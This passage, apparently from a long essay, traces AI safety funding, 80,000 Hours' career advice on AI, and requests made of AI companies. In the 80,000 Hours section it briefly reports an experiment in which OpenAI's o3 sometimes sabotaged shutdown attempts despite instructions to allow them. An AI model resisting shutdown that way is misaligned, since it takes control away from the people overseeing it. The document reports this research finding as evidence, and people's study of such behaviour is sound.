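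In 2015, Karnofsky had worried that the problem was no longer neglected, because the events that convinced him, Bostrom's book and Musk's gift, might have convinced other donors too and already attracted enough money. His staff found only a few organisations devoted to the problem, and these had little connection to mainstream AI research. An early review by Karnofsky and his colleagues had put the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each. Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, and they knew of no other private funder on that scale.

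His greatest doubt had been whether the problem was tractable. Transformative AI could easily be more than 100 years away, and current technical work might be irrelevant to it. But if it arrived within 20 years, it was more likely to use methods similar to existing ones. Researchers had also described problems that people could start on immediately. Even if particular projects failed, they would train people who could work on the danger when it was closer.

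He mainly committed senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. Few projects were ready to receive a large grant. Before recommending large sums, the staff would have to meet researchers, identify the most important technical problems and find people to work on them, which might take a long time.

He particularly wanted leading AI researchers to take part, because he trusted them more than his own staff to judge technical work. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and spoken to 25, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They were less sceptical than he had expected, and most had not thought much about the risks. But a few prominent researchers whom he expected to be very sceptical had declined to talk, so the conversations probably understated the field's scepticism.

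His fear of premature regulation affected what he would fund. He thought people with grants to study the misuse of AI would have a reason to draw attention to it, and worried officials might then slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He was interested in supporting independent policy analysis, even if it only argued against regulation for the time being. His caution was reasonable when AI systems posed few serious dangers, but policy expertise also takes years to build, and governments might need it at short notice.

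### The growth of funding

Before Open Philanthropy entered the field, a few individuals paid for most of the work. In *SIAI* (2011), a Less Wrong reader went through the Institute's tax forms and found that three people gave $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from Thiel. These gifts made up most of the public's donations that year, though he had expected many small donors.

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In August 2016 it awarded about $5.5 million over five years to the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple's foundation put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy began funding policy work on a large scale in 2019, when it awarded $55 million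 over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

The FTX Future Fund looked likely to become a second funder of similar size. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues started it in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year, possibly as much as $1 billion, to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many of its grants. Effective Ventures, the group of charities to which 80,000 Hours then belonged, later agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's creditors. Organisations that had hired people because they had been promised a grant had to find other money or shrink.

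The largest increase came after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that the funder's AI commitments had more than doubled in 2025 and would probably exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

| Year | Sum | What it covers | What it leaves out | Source |
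|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $323,000 | Three donors' gifts to the Singularity Institute | Smaller gifts and conference income | *SIAI* |
| 2009 | $541,080 | The Institute's budget | FHI and all other groups | Karnofsky |
| About 2015 | $2 million a year | MIRI's and FHI's budgets together | Universities, companies and newer groups | Karnofsky |
| 2015 | $10 million | Musk's gift for research grants | Other donors; the money lasted several years | Karnofsky |
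| 2016 | $5.5 million | Technical research at Russell's centre, over five years | The centre's other income | Open Philanthropy's grant record |
| 2017 | $30 million | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI's other income | Forbes India |
| 2019 | $55 million | Policy research at Georgetown, over five years | Other policy groups | Open Philanthropy's grant record |
| 2022 | About $160 million | FTX Future Fund commitments | The share for AI; recipients never got some of the money | The fund's website |
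| 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Other funders and companies' own research | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | The same | The same | Coefficient Giving |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total, because some are budgets, some are single gifts and some are multi-year commitments. Only rough estimates exist for the field as a whole. 80,000 Hours put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020.

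The recent totals do not give separate figures for technical research and field-building, and they do not list governance, although Coefficient Giving also funds policy work. Individual grants give some idea of the balance. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical research group, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

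Epoch's grant comes to about $23 million a year, so the total for 2026 overstates what grantees will spend in that year, but commitments will still have grown about sixfold since 2024. Under the logarithmic rule behind the neglectedness formula, sixfold growth across the whole field would cut the value of the next dollar to about a sixth. Coefficient Giving still has reasons to spend more. It expects transformative AI sooner than it did before, which makes the work more important. It also expects many new donors, and wants organisations to grow early enough to use those donors' money well.

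Staff time remains the funder's main constraint, as it was in 2016. The funder has responded by making larger grants, spending less time on each and asking existing grantees to propose bigger plans. This distributes money faster, but an organisation that triples in size may not produce three times as much good research.

### What small donors should do

In 2012 a small donor could choose between two institutes. As the number of groups grew, few donors had time to compare them, and many left the decision to specialists. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Someone giving $500 would struggle to find and assess such recipients alone.

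Other donors wanted to choose for themselves. Each December from 2016 to 2021, a writer called Larks reviewed the year's AI safety research and compared the organisations that had produced it. He gave his own choice of charity in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

The growth of Open Philanthropy complicated both approaches. Suppose a research group needs $1 million and a large funder is ready to supply whatever is missing. If a small donor gives $1,000, the funder gives $999,000 and the group does the same work, so the donor has in effect given $1,000 to the funder. A gift to a group that the funder will not support, or has not yet noticed, is more likely to change what happens.

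Such gaps became easier to find in 2024, when Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several kinds of work. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs a fund open to anyone, looked for some of these gaps. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for that fund, explains that Longview's AI team supported American policy advocacy in 2025 because the advocacy was short of money. The team also helped start research on whether digital minds could be sentient and on controls built into computer chips. Longview directed more than $50 million that year, including money for work on nuclear and biological risks.

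Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) is a long list of charities, most of which he had assessed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn and others make grants. In 2021 he had struggled to find applicants worth funding, but by 2025 the fund had more good applications than it could support. He advised people giving a sum that was large for them to do their own research, and people giving a small sum to do only as much checking as the sum justified, since the effort of choosing might otherwise stop them from giving at all. For readers in a hurry, he marked the groups he was most confident about.

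Relying on an adviser's recommendations is sensible for someone with $200 to give, since ten hours of research would cost more than the gift. But if thousands of people do the same, their money goes to the groups one busy adviser happened to know. Mowshowitz warned that he had not had time to investigate every promising applicant seriously.

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a platform that people giving at least $100,000 a year can join. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Each funder draws a curve for every applicant, showing how the value of another dollar falls as the applicant receives more. The funders then take turns giving to whichever applicant offers them the most value.

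Suppose one funder most wants a laboratory to receive its first $100,000, and after that would rather support a training course. Once the laboratory has $100,000, from anyone, this funder's money goes to the course. Funders with similar preferences therefore share the cost of a popular project instead of each waiting for the others to pay. The platform takes 3% of the money, and the evaluators whose advice funders follow take 2%. Fees on $1 million of grants would be up to $50,000, which may be cheap compared with hiring staff to assess applicants.

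### Political giving

In 2025 some advisers began to recommend donations to politicians, which the earlier lists had hardly mentioned. In an October post on LessWrong, the researcher Eric Neyman asked readers to consider donating to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models.

American election law makes small donors unusually important here. Charitable foundations may not support candidates, and in the 2026 elections an individual could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Moskovitz could therefore give Bores no more than $7,000, the same limit that applied to any other individual. A gift to a candidate also buys more advertising than the same gift to an outside group, because broadcasters must offer candidates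 their lowest rates shortly before an election.

Political gifts have drawbacks. They are not tax-deductible, and foreigners without permanent residence may not make them. The government publishes the names of people who give more than $200, so a donor who later wants a job with the other party may regret it. The effect is also hard to predict, because the candidate may lose, or may win and change nothing.

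Outside groups known as super PACs can raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one of them, Leading the Future, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group opposed state AI laws and chose Bores as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. About 2,900 people would have to give the maximum of $7,000 each to match Anthropic's gift, and more than 14,000 to match Leading the Future's reported starting fund.

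Ten years after Karnofsky worried about premature regulation, Anthropic, an AI company, was paying to elect people who would regulate AI, and donors on both sides considered the laws important enough to spend millions on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in what those laws require, so its gift to help these candidates is not a neutral endorsement of their policies.

### The influence of a few funders

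Critics have argued that a handful of donors decide what counts as AI safety. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a community based on effective altruism and concern for the long-term future. They looked at four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. They argued that these strengthen one another and spread the community's moral beliefs along with its claims about AI.

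Money can reinforce this process when a funder pays for a forecast that AI will arrive soon, uses it to justify more grants, and hires from the groups it has supported. A researcher who thinks present harms such as discrimination matter more may find few grants, and so have little chance to produce evidence that would change the funder's mind. This criticism does not show that the forecasts are wrong, since a small community can notice something important before others do. But the number of organisations that agree with a funder is weak evidence for its view if the same funder pays for most of them.

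Karnofsky had already acknowledged part of the problem in 2016, when he wrote that his views might come from an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists, though he did not think this a fatal objection. His remedies were to seek out sceptics and to rely on AI researchers to assess technical proposals. In his account of how he changed his mind, he also defended giving a few people a lot of influence over grants. He argued that ambitious philanthropy depends on judgement, much as an investment firm depends on its leaders' view of the world.

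Coefficient Giving has since tried to bring in more donors. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to all its causes, according to its summary of its chief executive's annual letter. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. More donors now share the cost, but control has spread less because the same staff still advise on the grants. The recent push for speed may leave decisions to even fewer people, since a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. Tsimerman's institute received its first $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

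Some of the funders also own part of the industry they worry about. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes how people who made money from technology, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, fund work on its consequences. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. He and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large profit would go to charity, and to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit personally from the stake, but their charitable budget still grows if Anthropic does well.

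New donors may soon make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and more dependent on AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked the next wave of funding, potentially $40 billion a year, to two companies selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz expected employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to give away some of what they earned from such sales.

Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen to this money if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had got a probability of 10% from Claude and thought the true figure might be higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could hit old and new donors at the same time. Someone else suggested that this might matter less than it seemed, because safety money would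 be worth much less if AI had stalled.

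## Career advice from 80,000 Hours

William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical career. It became famous for earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job in order to donate much of the income. By 2016 it was advising most people to do the important work themselves, and it ranked AI first among the world's problems. Since 2025 it has put nearly all its new effort into AGI.

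### The case for earning to give

In *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, MacAskill (2013) compared a career in finance with one at a charity. By his figures, a banker would typically earn more than $10 million over a lifetime and a charity worker about $2.5 million. The banker could give away half, enough to pay for two charity workers, and still live on twice as much as either of them.

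He also asked what would happen if a person did not take a job. Someone who knows CPR does no good by pushing aside a trained person who is already giving it to a heart attack victim. Competition for charity jobs is fierce, so if one applicant turned a job down, someone nearly as good would take it. Finance jobs are even more competitive, but the next applicant would probably not give away half the salary, since the average American household gave less than 5% of its income.

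Suppose a charity's best applicant would do 100 units of good a year and the runner-up 90. The best applicant adds only 10 units by taking the job. If she goes into banking instead and donates enough to hire two more people who each do 90, she adds 180. This works only if charities have good applicants they can't afford to hire, which MacAskill thought was true of the sector. It was doubtful for AI risk, since the Singularity Institute had struggled to find skilled authors even for papers that donors wanted to fund.

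Another advantage was the freedom to choose a charity. MacAskill wrote that training a guide dog for one blind person cost about $40,000, while curing someone of trachoma, a disease that destroys sight, cost less than $25. A donor can also switch to a better charity every year, which is more often than most employees can change jobs.

The socialist Pete Mills attacked the idea in an exchange with Todd and his colleague Sebastian Farquhar, which *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist* paraphrases. Mills argued that people with lucrative careers come to share the interests of capital, and cannot push for political change without endangering those careers. Todd and Farquhar answered that research and advocacy were also good options, and that Friedrich Engels had paid for Karl Marx's research. They added that if one person turned down a harmful job, someone else would do it anyway.

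The argument that someone else would do the harmful job anyway is weak, because a talented recruit may do it better than the person she replaces. 80,000 Hours later took a stricter view in *Earning to give*, which advises against harmful careers even when the donations seem to outweigh the harm, and warns that people who think they are the exception are almost certainly wrong.

At first, earning to give raised little money relative to the publicity it received. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?* (2014) estimated that the organisation had caused £50,000 of donations in three years, and forecast £500,000 in the next three as supporters started work and their salaries rose.

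### When skilled people became scarcer than money

In July 2015 MacAskill asked three colleagues what share of altruistic graduates from good universities who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers and his own ranged from 10% to 20%. 80,000 Hours (2015) published the figures to correct the impression that it advised nearly everyone to earn to give.

MacAskill gave several reasons for the low figures. Effective altruist organisations generally said they were short of talented people more than money. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, planned to spend billions of dollars over the next few decades and would need people to spend it well. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy were now funding research on AI risk, which had been extremely obscure a couple of years earlier. Many people would also consider earning to give only because they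 already liked a well-paid career, so someone open to any career could choose a more neglected option.

MacAskill admitted that his colleagues had once recommended earning to give to a larger share of people and used it heavily in their marketing. In *Wall St, charity and saving the world* (2013), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a co-founder had called it only one way of making a difference. But journalists liked it because it was simple and controversial, and MacAskill regretted not having pushed them towards the organisation's other advice. In 2015, according to the same blog, the organisation's main page on earning to give carried a warning that it dated from 2012 and was out of date.

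Peter Hurford disagreed with the new figures and suggested, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, that 50% or even 80% of people should earn to give, partly because each employee of an effective altruist organisation could find uses for a lot of donated money. The shortage of people may also have been mild. Organisations that 80,000 Hours informally surveyed at a conference said, on average, that they were only slightly shorter of people than of money.

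MacAskill said the figures came from a straw poll of four colleagues. His argument about AI was stronger, because two rich donors can change the finances of a small field within months, while a new researcher takes years to train. He acknowledged that such a field might later grow and need much more money.

Jeff Kaufman, one of the organisation's own examples, followed the same path. As a software engineer at Google, he could give away $125,000 of a $250,000 salary at a time when the head of a nonprofit might earn $65,000. In 2022 he left to work on a system for detecting pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. He still donates, but much less, and expects to do most of his good through his job.

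80,000 Hours had also featured Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had founded FTX to give his fortune away. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours wrote that it was ashamed of having promoted Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud in 2023. It also became warier of advising people to try to get extremely rich. It now considers earning to give worth thinking about but not usually the best choice, and recommends it mainly to people who are well suited to a lucrative job or do not want to leave one.

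### How the advice on AI changed

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* announced a problem profile, the organisation's name for a guide to a problem and the careers that might help with it. Funding for work on the risks of superintelligence was then well under $10 million a year. The main opportunity was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics on keeping an AI's goals in line with human intentions. Readers without those skills would have found little to do except donate or support the researchers. In 2017 a fuller version put the risk of a serious catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 to 10%.

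Benjamin Hilton rewrote the profile in 2022 as *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at about 10%. He based this guess on other people's estimates, and thought that experts who put the risk as low as 0.5% or much higher than 50% could be right. He recommended technical research, research on strategy and policy, and jobs where people could put good policies into effect. He also suggested support roles such as operations (running an organisation's finances, offices and hiring).

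In 2025 80,000 Hours replaced his profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which gives a range of other people's estimates but no single figure of its own. The widest range came from researchers who reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2021. They put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at anything from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A group of people with strong forecasting records raised its estimate from 0.3% to 1% after discussing the question as a team.

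These figures cannot show whether the risk rose after 2022, because they cover different dates and kinds of catastrophe. 80,000 Hours thinks that even a 1% chance of human extinction deserves serious attention. A 1% chance is enough to justify work on the problem, but the choice between working on AI and, say, pandemics could still depend on whether the true figure is 1% or 10%.

The evidence behind the profile changed too. Qureshi writes in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that Hilton had made a mostly theoretical case, while the new version drew on recent experiments. In one, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down, even after being told to allow them. 80,000 Hours says such results give the theory some support but are far from definitive.

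By 2025 the organisation was suggesting 14 kinds of work. Besides technical research and governance, they included:

- Information security: preventing thieves from copying or tampering with a powerful model.
- AI hardware: learning enough about chips to help steer how people use them.
- Communication and journalism: explaining the risks to officials and the public, and holding companies to account.
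- Operations: helping safety organisations to hire, manage and grow.
- Grantmaking: finding good projects and deciding which to fund.

Earning to give came last, with the comment that many great organisations needed money. The longer list reflects a larger field, since a group of 100 people needs a human resources manager more than a group of three mathematicians does. It also makes choosing harder. In 2016 readers could quickly work out whether they were suited to the main recommendation, but now they have to compare jobs as different as chip design and journalism.

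### Counting the people

Hilton estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, two-thirds of them on technical research. His 90% confidence interval ran from 100 to 1,500. A reader asked why there were so few when AI had been a priority for most of a decade. Hilton answered that he had left out people still training and people working on other harms from AI. He added that the field had barely existed ten years earlier, so few senior people could teach newcomers.

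He made a more careful estimate a few months later, published in 80,000 Hours' January 2023 update. He used three sources: a database of organisations and their staff, an estimate by Gavin Leech that included academics, and one by Stephen McAleese. After adjusting them to fit his definitions, he got 196, 580 and 267 full-time workers on technical safety, and 151, 100 and 81 on governance and strategy. He combined each set with a geometric mean:

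technical = ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance and strategy = ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

That makes about 400 people in total, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The increase from 300 came from better counting, not from growth in the field. The three sources often covered the same organisations, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent counts would be. Hilton also guessed that another 800 people worked in supporting jobs, but his interval ran from 2 to 2,357.

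McAleese published a new count in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He listed every organisation he could find and estimated its staff using web searches and an AI research tool.

| Year | Technical | Other | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first estimate | 200 | 100 | 300 | Hilton |
| 2022, revised | 300 | 100 | 400 | 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 | McAleese |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 | McAleese |
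| 2025 | No separate figure | No separate figure | A few thousand | 80,000 Hours |

By McAleese's figures, technical work doubled in three years while governance, advocacy and other non-technical work grew fivefold. The non-technical figure is less reliable. One commenter said McAleese had missed dozens of organisations, and McAleese agreed to add those he had not come across. His revised model also gave higher figures for earlier years than his old one, so some of the apparent growth comes from a more complete list. He did not count people who worked on safety only part of the time, such as a researcher who tests models one month and works on alignment the next.

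80,000 Hours thinks the total is higher because many people do relevant work without calling it AI safety. Even a few thousand people would be a small number for a whole field, since one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. But how the field is defined can make it look neglected. One commenter on the 2023 estimate objected that it excluded researchers whose work was technically identical to that of the people it counted, and warned that this could put off scientists who were becoming concerned about AI on their own.

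### Training programmes and scarce jobs

Career advice did not give people the skills to do safety research, so other organisations set up courses and fellowships. BlueDot Impact, for example, teaches introductory online courses on alignment and governance. MATS, which began in 2021, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Fellowships in Washington and London offer similar support to people who want to work on policy.

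MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation. But MATS accepts fewer than one applicant in ten and chooses people who already look promising, many of whom would have found AI safety work without the programme. Most technical fellowships publish little about what happens to their participants.

Programmes this selective disappoint many people. If 1,000 people apply to a programme, 70 get in and 80% of those find work in the field, it produces 56 safety workers and turns away 930 applicants. Some of the 930 will succeed elsewhere, but others may have left a good career or chosen a degree because of the advice.

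Applicants had complained about this before the training programmes grew. In 2018 Open Philanthropy received more than 800 applications for research jobs and hired five people. The next year an anonymous applicant described on the EA Forum how hard it was to get a job at an effective altruist organisation. Many readers, who had heard for years that these organisations were short of talent, recognised the experience.

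Both could be true, because an organisation may search for months for someone who can lead a research team while rejecting hundreds of bright graduates who need someone to lead them. Todd had tried to explain this in late 2018 by advising people to talk about shortages of particular skills rather than of talent in general. But the simpler message about a general talent shortage had already spread, much as earning to give had.

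In 2026 Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that organisations were short of people for operations, communications and policy as well as research, and that newcomers could enter such jobs within a couple of months. That is plausible for an accountant or press officer with ten years' experience, but less helpful to a graduate without such experience. The recent growth in funding should create more junior jobs if organisations can find enough managers.

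### The shift to AGI in 2025

In March 2025 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AGI were not yet in place, so people had a chance to influence them. The organisation also lacked the staff to cover AI properly while still researching every other problem.

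80,000 Hours published the same plan on its website under the title *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Until January 2026 that page gave the date for AGI as 2030, and it now describes AGI as plausible "within the next decade". The organisation still considers 2030 plausible, but thinks AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%. It has kept the strategy, which is reasonable if the main point is to act before governments and companies settle the rules. However, the later date weakens the case for dropping everything else at once.

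80,000 Hours continued some work on other problems after the shift. It kept its old articles and podcasts online and went on listing jobs in other fields, though it became more selective about them. Its advisers would still talk to people interested in animal welfare or another of its top problems, but applied a higher bar to applicants who were not mainly interested in AI. It continued to write about biological and nuclear risks where AI might make them worse. It also said that some people trying to do the most good should not work on AI. In June 2026 it still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems.

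A reader called Rocky was excited about the new direction but sad to lose the old organisation. She would have preferred a separate project for AGI, because a trusted site that introduced people to many problems had taken 13 years to build and smaller groups could not quickly replace it. She also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

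80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but that its existing site did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It agreed about nuclear and biological risks, and said the old material would remain useful to people who doubted its view of AI. It admitted that it might reach fewer of its traditional readers, which could even reduce its effect on AI.

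Another reader, who ran introductory events at a university, complained that the change came without warning and that students she sent to the site might now feel pressure to work on AI before they had considered the alternatives. Someone replied that effective altruist organisations had favoured AI for years while presenting themselves as neutral, and that young people could make better decisions if 80,000 Hours was open about it. This is a good reply to the charge of sudden change, but it doesn't address the loss of research. A student who cares most about malaria can still read the old advice, but 80,000 Hours is unlikely to update it.

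### Three scenarios and two careers

Todd published a new book in May 2026, also called *80,000 Hours*, about how to find a career that does good. He told 80,000 Hours that he found it useful to plan around three scenarios:

- Fast: companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030.
- Medium: shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.
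- Slow: current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for decades.

In an interview with Michaelson, Todd said there was at least a one-in-three chance of far more powerful AI within two to five years. Some people would plan only for this fast scenario because fewer people will have worked on safety by then, as Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015. Todd accepts part of this argument but thinks it leaves out how much more some people could do later. A first-year student may not graduate before 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might have 10 or 100 times as much influence as a new graduate.

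Suppose the fast scenario has a 30% chance, the medium one has a 40% chance, and help is worth three times as much in the fast one. A new graduate who starts direct work now contributes 1 unit in either scenario. If she spends several years building expertise first, she contributes nothing in the fast scenario and 10 units in the medium one.

- Start now: (0.3 × 3 × 1) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.3
- Build expertise first: 0.4 × 10 = 4

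A senior official could contribute 50 units immediately, or 60 after several more years.

- Act now: (0.3 × 3 × 50) + (0.4 × 50) = 65
- Wait: 0.4 × 60 = 24

So the graduate should prepare and the official should act, even though they agree about AI. If the graduate thought the fast scenario had a 90% chance and the medium one 10%, starting now would be worth 2.8 units to her and waiting would be worth 1. Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* similarly describes Todd as advising people to ask when their own impact will be greatest, rather than exactly when AGI will arrive.

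The choice is usually less stark than this, because a junior job in AI safety also builds expertise. Todd recalled that 80,000 Hours had encouraged people to start working on AI around 2016, and that many who did now hold senior positions in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. He almost wished he had joined them instead of building the effective altruism movement. However, he would be more likely to hear about these people than about those who tried and could not find a job, who are also harder to count.

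Todd also wants people to stop seeing AI as a problem only for technical researchers. He thinks loss of control is probably still the most important risk, but that addressing the danger of AI concentrating power in a few hands requires people who understand politics and institutions. His example of a successful change of direction is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy, and later led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

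### Working for an AI company

80,000 Hours has long suggested that people consider AI safety jobs at the companies building the most powerful systems, which are some of the best paid in the field. In 2017 it interviewed Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, about joining the field. Employees can study models that outsiders cannot examine, argue for caution before a release, and learn skills they can use elsewhere. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI in 2021, founded a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, and later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

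The main objection is that these employees help their companies compete. The harm is clearest when they make models more capable, but safety research can also make a product more reliable and easier to sell, as Christiano's work on human feedback did. A respected safety team may reassure officials and attract idealistic recruits even if managers ignore its advice.

People sometimes answer that the company would hire someone else anyway. Todd and Farquhar once used this argument to defend earning to give, but it is particularly weak here. Companies have offered leading AI researchers tens of millions of dollars, which they would hardly do if the next applicant were nearly as good. For safety jobs, however, the difference between applicants can be a reason to take the job, since a cautious person may do a lot of good if the next applicant cares less about catastrophe.

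Carlsmith took such a job in 2025, leaving Open Philanthropy to help shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He said publicly that he thought the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should impose such a risk. He still expected to do more good there than by staying away. Someone who shares his estimate could reasonably refuse if they thought that Anthropic was speeding up the AI race or that their presence would make the company look safer than it was.

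Several people who tried to influence a company from within have since given up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. A month later Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had taken second place to attractive products. He then joined Anthropic. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a public letter about how hard it was to act on one's values under pressure.

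These resignations show that a senior safety job does not guarantee influence. But they are a biased sample, because people who persuade a company to delay a release rarely say so publicly. The people who stay are not neutral either, since many own shares in the company.

After Leike's departure, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He thought the company had treated its safety staff so badly that nobody should send it more of them. 80,000 Hours replied that it had stopped listing OpenAI's other vacancies but would keep listing safety and security jobs, because good people in them might make a large difference. In the plan it revised in 2026, 80,000 Hours still warns that employees of AI companies can do a lot of accidental harm, and says they need to stay firmly committed to having a positive impact.

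That commitment is easier to keep for someone who can afford to leave. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed it would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, and he kept the shares, but he could not have known that when he refused.

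## What AI companies were asked to do

An employee who wants an AI company to be more careful can argue or resign, but executives and investors decide what the company builds, so some advisers addressed the companies directly. The Singularity Institute did this in its 2001 guidelines, before anyone had a system advanced enough to need them. By 2023 millions of people were using AI products, and advisers were making more practical requests about how to protect models from theft, who should make a company's final decisions, and when the company should stop.

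### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety.

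OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, but it kept the right to judge whether the rival shared its values. Two companies that each thought the other careless could both make this promise and keep racing without breaking it. OpenAI still cited the promise as one of its sources of good incentives in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), but left it out of the principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. That reasoning counts against letting any single project win, even a careful one.

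### Karnofsky's requests of February 2023

Karnofsky wrote *What AI companies can do today to help*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, for companies that were advancing the state of the art or might later control very powerful systems. He said that for each request he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort, but he chose not to. He also disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and owned shares in both.

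He wanted companies to put more talent into alignment research by hiring for safety teams, giving those teams influence and moving their most adaptable researchers onto the problem. He also asked for research on misuse and partnerships with outside scientists. He wanted this because he thought the work was at a very early stage and powerful AI might not be far off.

Karnofsky asked for strong security because he pictured cautious and incautious developers racing each other. If the cautious ones are ahead, they can use some of their lead to work on safety. But anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that store its abilities, has the model, so a single theft could wipe out the lead. Defences against a determined government might take years to build, so he wanted companies to start before they had a commercial reason to.

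On standards, he asked companies to say in advance which abilities would make a system dangerous and what they would do if they found them. He hoped the practice would spread from the leading companies to newcomers, since refusing might put off employees and investors. He hoped it would then spread into national laws and treaties. He thought even a loosely worded promise would make it harder for managers to release an unsafe system.

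#### Governance and preparing to slow down

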